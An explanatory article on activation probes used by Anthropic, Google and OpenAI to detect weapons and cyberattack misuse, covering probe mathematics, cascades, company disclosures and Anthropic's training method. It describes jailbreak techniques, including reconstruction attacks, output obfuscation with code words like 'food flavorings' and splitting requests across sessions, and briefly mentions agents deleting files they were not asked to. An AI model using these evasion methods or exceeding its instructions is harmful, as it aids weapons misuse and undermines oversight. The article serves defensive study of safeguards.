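# Activation probes as misuse safeguards in deployed frontier AI models

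## What a probe is and why developers wanted a cheaper safeguard

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a tool for studying the intermediate layers of neural networks. Ten years later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each reported running probes on traffic to their models to identify people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. Probes are attractive largely because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, whereas the safeguard that Anthropic published in early 2025 added nearly a quarter.

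### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer recalculates it using the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

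The intermediate lists are the activations. There is one list for each token at each layer. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries, and researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A single entry seldom has an obvious meaning, but the whole vector has to carry whatever the later layers need to predict what comes next, including a good deal about the subject and purpose of a request. If the vectors from harmful requests tend to lie in one region and those from harmless requests in another, a very simple classifier can tell them apart.

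A probe works if the two groups of vectors are separable, regardless of what, if anything, the model understands about the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, compares these internal states to gut intuitions, which claims more than the method needs.

### How a linear probe reaches a decision

The simplest probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. For activations x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the score is

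σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns large negative totals into scores near 0, large positive totals into scores near 1, and a total of exactly zero into 0.5. The total before the sigmoid is applied is called the logit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula for Anthropic's probe. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), is also based on it.

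Suppose a toy model has only four activations per token, and for one token they are 0.5, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.3. The probe's weights are 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −2.0, and its bias is −1.0. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 0.6, −0.4, 1.8 and −0.6, which add up to 1.4. Adding the bias leaves 0.4, and the sigmoid function converts that to a score of about 0.60. For a second token, the activations are 0.1, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The same weights and bias give −2.7, which the sigmoid converts to a score of about 0.06.

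The developer turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it. The first token triggers a flag at a threshold of 0.5, but neither token does at 0.8.

To train the probe's weights and bias, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the language model. Probes used in practice are more complex than the toy example. They must combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict, and some use activations from many layers or replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

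At any threshold, the classifier can make two kinds of mistakes: false positives, which are harmless cases it flags, and false negatives, which are harmful cases it misses. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives, and blocking everything would give perfect recall but make the model useless. Because harmful requests are rare, even a tiny false positive rate matters. If ten in a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches them all but also flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones, it will raise about a thousand false alarms per million conversations, or a hundred for every real case.

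### Misuse and the layers of protection

The companies use these classifiers against only a few dangers. Anthropic's work covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but mainly the first two. Google DeepMind's probe paper covers cyberattacks, and OpenAI guards against both kinds of danger. Cyberattacks are harder for a classifier to handle because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts closely resemble everyday requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests.

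Developers use several layers of protection to keep malicious users from getting useful answers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers that check prompts and replies during the conversation and can stop a reply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes offline monitoring, which can use stronger classifiers because no user is waiting for the result, but which cannot step in immediately. OpenAI may also restrict, suspend or ban a user whose requests form a worrying pattern, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Both companies exempt some vetted users from part of the blocking, since a vaccine laboratory or a security firm may have good reason to ask questions that other users should not.

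Refusal training was not enough because of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help it is meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works on most or all prohibited requests in a domain, so it in effect turns a guarded model into an unguarded one. When Anthropic committed in 2023 to stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

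In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a large automated set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model protected only by its refusal training. The model blocked 14% of them. This figure applies to potent attacks rather than ordinary traffic, because the team had first removed every prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. A second comparison used prompts written by human red-teamers, people hired or invited to defeat a safeguard. Many of them had reworded their questions until they looked innocent, and refusal training added almost no protection against that style of attack. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% of the time against one with it. The rewording explains the low success rate even on the unprotected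 model.

Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests and that its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI still kept its classifiers. Even at Astra's rate, about one attempt in twelve gets past the model, and an attacker can try again.

The companies are particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks because of how they expect serious harm to happen. Anthropic assumes that someone with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress towards a weapon. Its safeguards therefore do not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. OpenAI reasons similarly about cyberattacks, which take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model in which an attacker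 has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needs ten steps would then get full detail on all ten about 0.6% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak would make them dependent, because an attacker who has one gets all ten answers. The model also leaves out the threat that Anthropic admits its safeguards cover less well, where a small amount of guidance is enough.

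### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of language models separate from the one they guard. They are named for the "constitution" researchers wrote to train them, a plain-language list of what the system should permit (explaining high-school chemistry) and what it should block (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without refusal training then generated prompts and replies for each category. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the full set. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply after every token so that it could stop an answer partway through.

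Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype designed only for robustness. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which is too much for a commercial product.

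So the team built a second version on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It blocked over 95% of the automated jailbreak attempts, against the 14% that refusal training had managed. The paper gives two costs for it, and both have since become the baseline for judging probes:

| What the team measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in refusals | 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
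| Extra computation | 23.7% | Estimated cost per token on sampled Claude.ai queries |

A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is about nineteen conversations, which Anthropic acknowledged was too few to be statistically significant in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its post announcing the paper. The rise was also measured only for classifiers covering chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the broader constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable on questions about chemistry, a difference hidden by an average over all traffic. The computing figure is an estimate that assumes an efficient implementation, and it is relative to the computation needed to run the guarded model.

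Cunningham and colleagues later quoted the first number as "a refusal rate of 0.38%", although it originally measured an increase over the unguarded model. The 2025 paper presented the system's drawbacks as compatible with practical deployment, but a year later Cunningham's team, which included several of the same people, wrote that these drawbacks had limited its viability.

The second version could also be broken. In a week-long public trial that February, 339 people attacked a demonstration system. On the sixth and seventh days, four of them got through all eight of its questions, one with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still deployed Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first only for biological weapons.

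### Why a probe is cheap, and how it works with other classifiers

An external classifier needs a lot of computation because it processes the whole conversation through its own layers, repeating much of the work the guarded model has already done. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway and normally discards, so the only added work is the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs several orders of magnitude less computation per token than even a small external classifier. Developers also did not need new training data to try probes, because the labelled examples generated from a constitution can train them too, as Sharma and colleagues had noted in the first paper.

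The saving comes with limits on where a probe can be used and what it can detect. A probe runs only where someone has access to the model's internals, and it fits only the model that supplied its training activations. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A linear probe can detect a distinction that the model's activations already express, but it cannot work through a disguised request step by step as a second language model might.

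Developers rarely propose to let a probe decide alone. One alternative is a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious or doubtful ones to an expensive classifier. The share passed on is called the escalation rate. If running an external classifier on every conversation would add 20% to the cost of running a model, an escalation rate of 10% reduces that to about 2%, plus the cost of the first stage. When the first stage flags a harmless conversation, the flag triggers a second check, which the company pays for, rather than a refusal, so developers can set the first threshold low and catch more misuse.

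The second classifier cannot correct a false negative from the first stage, however, because it never receives the case. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful conversations and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade's recall is about 90%, lower than that of either stage alone. Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. A conversation passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and is flagged without further review if the score is above the upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a language model.

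The other arrangement is the ensemble, in which two classifiers score the same case and the system combines their scores, for instance by averaging the logits. This helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Two text classifiers trained on the same data are likely to miss the same disguised requests, while a probe uses different evidence and may catch them. The system that Cunningham and colleagues later built uses both arrangements. A probe screens every exchange, and when it escalates one, its score still counts for slightly more than half of the final score.

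## What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic and Google published accounts of their misuse probes in January 2026, and OpenAI followed in July, when it released GPT-5.6. OpenAI names the models its probes run on and explains how a probe can lead to a blocked answer. Google DeepMind's researchers write that probes are used in Gemini but give few details. Anthropic reported a month of measurements on real traffic from a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard records its decisions without acting on them.

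Almost all of this information comes from the companies themselves. It is fairly good evidence that a safeguard exists, since a company has little to gain from claiming to have one that its engineers and invited testers would know was missing. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard works well, because the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

### Anthropic: a month of shadow deployment

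Anthropic's January announcement describes a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and an external classifier also checks those that look suspicious. The system can refuse a request only if the combined result from the probe and classifier supports it. The 2025 system checked prompts and replies separately, which attackers exploited by spreading a harmful request across the two.

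In the research paper behind Anthropic's post, Cunningham and colleagues describe a shadow deployment of the new system, so the reported refusals are ones it would have made. Someone who read only the post would reasonably conclude that the system refused real requests, because Anthropic reports a refusal rate from "one month of deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also calls the system "production-grade", but that term describes a standard of engineering. The estimate of the extra computation the system would need is also hypothetical, and it assumes that Anthropic applied the system to traffic for a different model, Claude Opus 4.0.

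The announcement therefore shows that the system ran on real conversations, but it does not give a date when the system began blocking them or name any model on which it did. Anthropic was more specific about the first Constitutional Classifiers, which went live with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic mentions refusal as the only consequence for the user. It does not mention transfer to a weaker model or exemptions, although its 2025 safeguards already included exemptions for some vetted users. Anthropic gives two reasons for using a probe besides its needing little compute. First, it says it found in testing that the probe and the external classifier catch different things. Second, it says attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. The post contains no measurement to support the second claim, which is the more important one for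 a safeguard that has to survive deliberate attack.

### Google: live probes, few particulars

Kramár and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings "have informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". Their introduction mentions only probes against cyberattacks and calls the deployment recent. Google's probes were therefore live by January 2026, at least against cyberattacks.

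The word "informed" does not establish which kind of probe Google deployed. Kramár and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared many kinds of probe, any of which might resemble the one in the product. They recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model, but neither statement about deployment reveals whether Google does this with live traffic, or what happens to a user whose prompt the probe flags. In describing the method, they write only that a high score allows the company to "run a misuse mitigation" instead of continuing, which could mean a refusal, a second check, or something else.

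Unlike the other companies' systems, the probes in these experiments read only the model's input. Kramár and colleagues list probes trained on outputs as a direction for future work. A probe on the input can act before the model writes anything, so the user does not receive part of a dangerous answer. But it cannot catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt. If Google's live probes also read only the input, another safeguard has to catch those replies.

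The paper contains formulas, datasets and training advice but very little about the product, partly because it is a case study for other developers who want to deploy probes. OpenAI has disclosed much more about its product than about these technical details.

### OpenAI: a new first stage for an existing system

OpenAI was already screening conversations in two stages before it added probes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers first picked out conversations on subjects such as biology and self-harm. A language model called Safety Reasoner then judged the outputs against a detailed list of harms. In some launches, this reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computation.

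OpenAI began treating its models as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. It added activation probes on 9 July with GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI rated all three "High" for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. High is one level below the top rating, Critical. Only Sol and Terra have the probes. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities, but it does not explain why Luna does not need probes when it has the same rating.

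OpenAI uses the probes in two ways, the more novel of which is an interrupt. While Sol or Terra is writing, a classifier monitors the model's activations for patterns suggesting that harmful content is about to appear. If it finds them, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system ends the answer; otherwise it resumes sending it. A false alarm from the probe therefore only delays an innocent user's answer, unless the second check makes the same mistake. OpenAI does not say how long the delay is. It uses the interrupt only for "higher risk use cases", which might mean certain subjects, products or types of customer.

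OpenAI's other use of probes is as a topic filter at the front of its older two-stage system, which scans all conversations. This probe's task is easier than the interrupt's because it only has to detect whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It should flag a student's harmless question about how viruses enter cells, for example, and the conversation then goes to the safety reasoner. A high flag rate at this stage would therefore be a poor measure of how often OpenAI disrupts legitimate use.

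OpenAI kept its older topic classifiers when it added probes. Both run on Sol and Terra, and a flag from either sends the conversation to the reasoner. If, for example, the older classifiers catch 95% of the relevant conversations, the probes catch 90%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 99.5%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same conversations. Adding probes can only increase the number of conversations that the compute-intensive reasoner has to read, unless OpenAI also made the older classifiers less sensitive. The probe in OpenAI's topic filter appears to widen coverage, whereas Anthropic uses its probe to avoid running a larger classifier on everything.

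The safety reasoner then classifies each response by category of harm, if any, and blocks those in the high-risk categories. Its limits are stricter than those OpenAI trains into the model itself. In cybersecurity, for example, it blocks large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities by AI agents and attacks that chain several exploits, unless the user has special access. In biology, it restricts help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process.

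OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The company gives no figures for how often both fail on the same request.

### How much the whole system catches

OpenAI publishes recall figures for the two-stage system on a deliberately difficult test set. The set combines borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that the company had not yet seen in use.

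| | Prompts | Generated text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI does not define the columns, but the overall figure appears to count cases caught by checking either the prompt or the text the model generates. If so, and if all the figures come from the same cases, checking the prompt catches about half of the biology cases that the check on generated text misses. In cybersecurity, it catches only about one in twenty-five of the missed cases, so it adds very little recall.

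These figures are for the whole system, and OpenAI does not report results with the activation classifiers turned off, so the probes' contribution cannot be separated out. OpenAI also reports recall without a false positive rate, which makes the figures hard to judge. The test cases are unusually hard, so the figures are also a poor estimate of the share of actual misuse that the system stops.

### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

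OpenAI kept both uses of probes when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the interrupt and the topic filter in almost the same words as the July description, and confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were the first models OpenAI deployed with activation classifiers.

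Most of Astra's new protection against misuse came from measures other than probes. Two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had done more work on training the model to refuse and on safeguards that consider several conversations at once. For GPT-5.6, the main additions had been the probes and better coverage of universal jailbreaks.

On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. This implies that GPT-6 Sol has activation classifiers and GPT-6 Luna does not, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

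Astra also has a monitor that users could mistake for the misuse system. It looks for signs that an AI agent is exceeding its instructions, for instance by deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. OpenAI says that this monitor reviews the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. It therefore differs from a misuse probe, and protects against the model's conduct more than the user's. Both can pause a session. A second automated check decides whether an answer paused by the misuse probe continues, while users of some products can review what happened after the agent monitor pauses a session and choose to resume.

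OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its most recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on 17 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both. It is unclear from that phrase which kinds of classifier the models have.

### What happens to a user after a flag

Because the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can obstruct legitimate work, OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is a reasonable compromise if the danger comes mainly from the strongest model's capabilities, since a weaker model can still give a security engineer some help but is less useful to an attacker. It does less for people whose work needs the strongest model.

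OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected the checks to disrupt more legitimate activity at launch than it ultimately intends them to.

Repeated flags can affect the whole account. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for further automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI's responses short of suspension include closer monitoring, stricter blocking and an invitation to apply for one of the trusted-access programmes. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product and share that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, which allows OpenAI to act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

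OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts that seem higher-risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests (those that could help either an attacker or a defender) that it would normally accept. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context about these users. Both measures address a weakness of any classifier that looks at one conversation at a time. An attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

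### What verified users may do

OpenAI runs separate access programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted organisations. Trusted Access for Cyber also accepts individuals, who must verify their identity and turn on additional account security. Members can get help that the classifiers would block for others, such as validating vulnerabilities or analysing malware. OpenAI continues to monitor members and still prohibits the most dangerous kinds of assistance.

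The size of the exemption is clearest from tests of Daybreak Blue, a form of access within the cyber programme. OpenAI measured how often its models completed tasks that defenders need to carry out, first with the standard safeguards and then with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
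| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit demonstrates that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. OpenAI regards writing one as useful defensive work, but users without special access get almost no help with it from Astra. OpenAI relies on identity checks to decide who gets that access. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests that goes beyond what Daybreak Blue is meant to allow.

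The table cannot show how much of the difference comes from the probes. A request may fail because the model refuses it or because a classifier blocks it, and OpenAI reports only whether the model completed the task.

Because of the exemptions, a stolen account in a trusted programme would also be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted identities, among other threats, which would explain why it requires extra account security and keeps its monitoring on.

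### What outside testers can confirm

Outsiders have tested some of these safeguards before release, with more access than ordinary customers have. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the exact wording of its policies, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels. Four private red-teaming companies received similar access. With this access, testers can confirm that the classifiers exist and respond to their prompts. But OpenAI publishes its own summary of their work in its system cards, without breaking down which classifier caught what.

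The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, compares versions of this later model with different safeguards in place. An early version with the system-level biological classifiers turned off rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

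This is better evidence than a company's description of its own system, because the comparison separates the model's refusals from the protection around it. For a time, the surrounding safeguards evidently blocked answers the model would have given. But SecureBio switched off the biological classifiers as a group, so the comparison doesn't show what the activation classifiers add. Neither OpenAI nor SecureBio reports a comparison with only the activation classifiers switched off.

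### The disclosures compared

| Source | Published | Models | Dangers covered | What the probe does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a probe and classifier together | Shadow deployment |
| Kramár and colleagues (Google) | January 2026 | User-facing Gemini | Cyberattacks | Scores the user's input, in the published experiments | Live |
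| OpenAI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Pauses answers for a second check; selects conversations by topic for the safety reasoner | Live |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and, by implication, GPT-6 Sol | Same as for GPT-5.6 | Same as for GPT-5.6 | Live |

The status column describes each system at the time of publication. Anthropic's entry in particular may not describe its current models.

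Some of the missing detail is missing on purpose. OpenAI has a longer internal report on its safeguards, which it withholds partly because the contents could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep thresholds and exact test prompts secret. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how often the system interrupts a harmless conversation, which is something customers and regulators might well want to know. The main gaps are these:

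- **Actual misuse stopped.** None of the three announcements includes a count of real attempts that a probe caught and the older safeguards would have missed.
- **Escalation.** Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card contains the share of live conversations that the probe passes to the next stage.
- **False alarms at OpenAI.** The company acknowledges that its safeguards obstruct legitimate users, but the GPT-5.6 card has no false positive rate for the activation classifiers or for the system as a whole.
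- **Construction at OpenAI.** Neither the GPT-5.6 card nor the GPT-6 card specifies which layers the classifiers read, what form they take or what data OpenAI trained them on. Outsiders cannot tell whether they resemble the probes that Anthropic and Google have described.
- **Consequences at Google.** The statements about deployment do not explain what a flagged user experiences, or whether a second classifier reviews the case first.
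- **Appeals.** OpenAI offers a retry on a weaker model and a route into its trusted-access programmes, but its account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards includes no way to contest an individual block.

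## How Anthropic built and tested its probe

Anthropic's probe evaluates a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training example has one label for a whole exchange (a prompt and the reply to it), with nothing to mark where the harm begins. Much of the design in the January 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues works around this mismatch. On a fixed set of old jailbreaks, the probe did nearly as well as a separate language model trained for the same job. It also flagged more harmless science, and a follow-up study in April found a likely cause.

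### The 2025 precursor

Several of the same researchers had already tried probes on the easier problem of judging a prompt before the model answers it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for requests about biological weapons on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They tested the detectors on a mix of harmless prompts and about 6,500 new harmful ones. About 4,000 of the harmful prompts were dangerous questions disguised in various ways, and the other 2,500 came from people who had red-teamed the first Constitutional Classifiers.

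The team compared detectors by log-space AUROC, which is roughly the average recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as rates from 1% to 10%, since a usable safeguard has to work at low false positive rates. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 2%.

The simplest probe averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt and scored the result. It did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison, which needs about 0.6% of the guarded model's computation. Averaging dilutes the evidence: twenty incriminating tokens in a 2,000-token prompt make up only 1% of the average. So the team kept the same training method but scored each token separately when using the probe. They then tracked an exponential moving average, which blends each new token's score sₜ with the running score so far:

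EMAₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·EMAₜ₋₁

With α set to 0.5, the latest five tokens determine about 97% of the running score, so a short harmful passage can raise it however long the prompt is. Anthropic used the highest running score as the prompt's final score. This improved the probe's performance to about that of a language model 2% the size of the guarded model.

Another variant ended the prompt by asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token. It did about as well but needed more computation. The best low-compute method retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier and roughly matched a separate language model a quarter of the guarded model's size.

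### Reading the reply together with the prompt

A detector that reads only the prompt will miss some attacks. Two kinds got past the first Constitutional Classifiers, which judged prompts and replies separately. In a reconstruction attack, the prompt breaks a harmful question into scattered pieces, such as the return values of small functions in a codebase, and tells the model to assemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model writes its answer in a code that the prompt sets up. For example, red-teamers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which can make a dangerous reply look like a recipe to a classifier that reads the reply without the prompt.

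These disguises also make the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but two such attacks lowered its accuracy to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggested to them that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

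Their remedy was the exchange classifier, an external classifier that first checks the prompt alone, then checks the prompt and the growing reply together after each batch of tokens. It needed no special training, because a classifier trained on prompts worked well on whole exchanges. Red-teamers broke it less often than the older pair of classifiers, but it cost more to run, so the team looked for a cheaper method.

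A linear probe has the same information without processing the text again. When the model computes the activations for a word in its reply, it draws on all the earlier tokens, including the prompt. If the model has to keep track of what "food flavorings" stands for to write the next step, those activations probably contain some trace of the real meaning.

### From token scores to a running verdict

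At each token t, the probe joins the activations from every layer end to end into one long vector ψₜ, and computes a logit and a probability from it:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b  and  pₜ = σ(zₜ)

This is the same formula as in the toy example with four activations, but the list of weights, W, is much longer. The result, pₜ, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text so far. In the team's illustration, a probe for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs 188,416 weights. Kramár and colleagues take activations from only one layer, in the middle of Gemini.

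Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the team averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token gets a logit of 8, perhaps because it names a pathogen, and the fifteen tokens before it each get −4. On its own, that token's logit would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average logit over the 16-token window is −3.25, which means a probability of about 4%. It takes a run of high scores, or one extreme score, to move the average far.

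The last ingredient is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which equals −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. It is close to zero when the probe is confidently right and grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. The team computes it at every position from the 16th token on, and then takes a weighted sum:

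Loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The second formula is a softmax, which converts numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting more weight. The positions that the probe currently scores as most harmful therefore count most. The temperature τ controls how much the weights favor these positions. When τ is near zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and when τ is large, all positions count equally. The team set τ to 1.

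### Two exchanges with the same opening

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues justify these weights with a pair of exchanges, A and B, that open with the same harmless text. A then turns harmful, while B stays harmless. Because the labels cover whole exchanges, the shared opening counts as harmful in A and harmless in B during training. If all positions have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the probe gives the opening a 50% chance of harm. A probe trained this way would give high scores to many ordinary openings.

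A small example (with invented numbers) makes the effect of the softmax easier to follow. Let each exchange have four positions, three in the opening and one after it. The probe gives the last position a logit of 3 in A and −4 in B, so it gets both endings right. The table has the total loss over the two exchanges for two ways of scoring the opening:

| Score for the shared opening | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
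|---|---|---|
| Logit 0 (50% chance of harm) | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Logit −4 (2% chance of harm) | 3.04 | 0.08 |

Softmax weights train the probe to score the opening as harmless, whereas equal weights train it to give the opening an intermediate score. In A, the one harmful position takes 99.7% of the weight, so the three positions where the label is misleading hardly affect the loss. Scoring all of A as harmless would still be penalized, because the weights always add up to 1 and would then be spread evenly over four scores that contradict the label.

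In B, the same rule heavily penalizes false alarms. If the probe confidently scored one position as harmful, that position would take nearly all the weight and incur a large loss. This suits a system in which a single flag stops the rest of the reply. The team computed the weights from the logit itself, not its absolute value, because using the absolute value would have penalized the probe for confidently scoring A's opening as harmless.

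McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had already used softmax weights in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* to combine the scores of all the tokens in a finished text into one verdict. Anthropic applies the weights to the losses instead, which leaves a usable score at every token. The team also tried the approach from the first Constitutional Classifiers, where the prediction at each position is the highest probability reached so far. This can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring position contributes to learning. The softmax loss did better than both this approach and a version that phased the maximum in gradually.

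When running, the probe uses an exponential moving average, like the one from 2025, instead of the 16-token average used in training. This requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last sixteen. The team did not try training with the exponential average, so the probe runs under slightly different conditions than it was trained under.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, rebuilt Anthropic's probe on open models and varied the running average's weight on the newest value from 0.1 to 0.7. Performance fell steadily as the weight rose, so the probe does better when the average draws on a fairly long run of values. At 0.1, the latest sixteen values supply about 81% of the score and older ones supply the rest.

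### The test on old jailbreaks

For the experiments, the team trained the probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They used about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges prepared for external classifiers, and adding more did not help. They labeled the exchanges with probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

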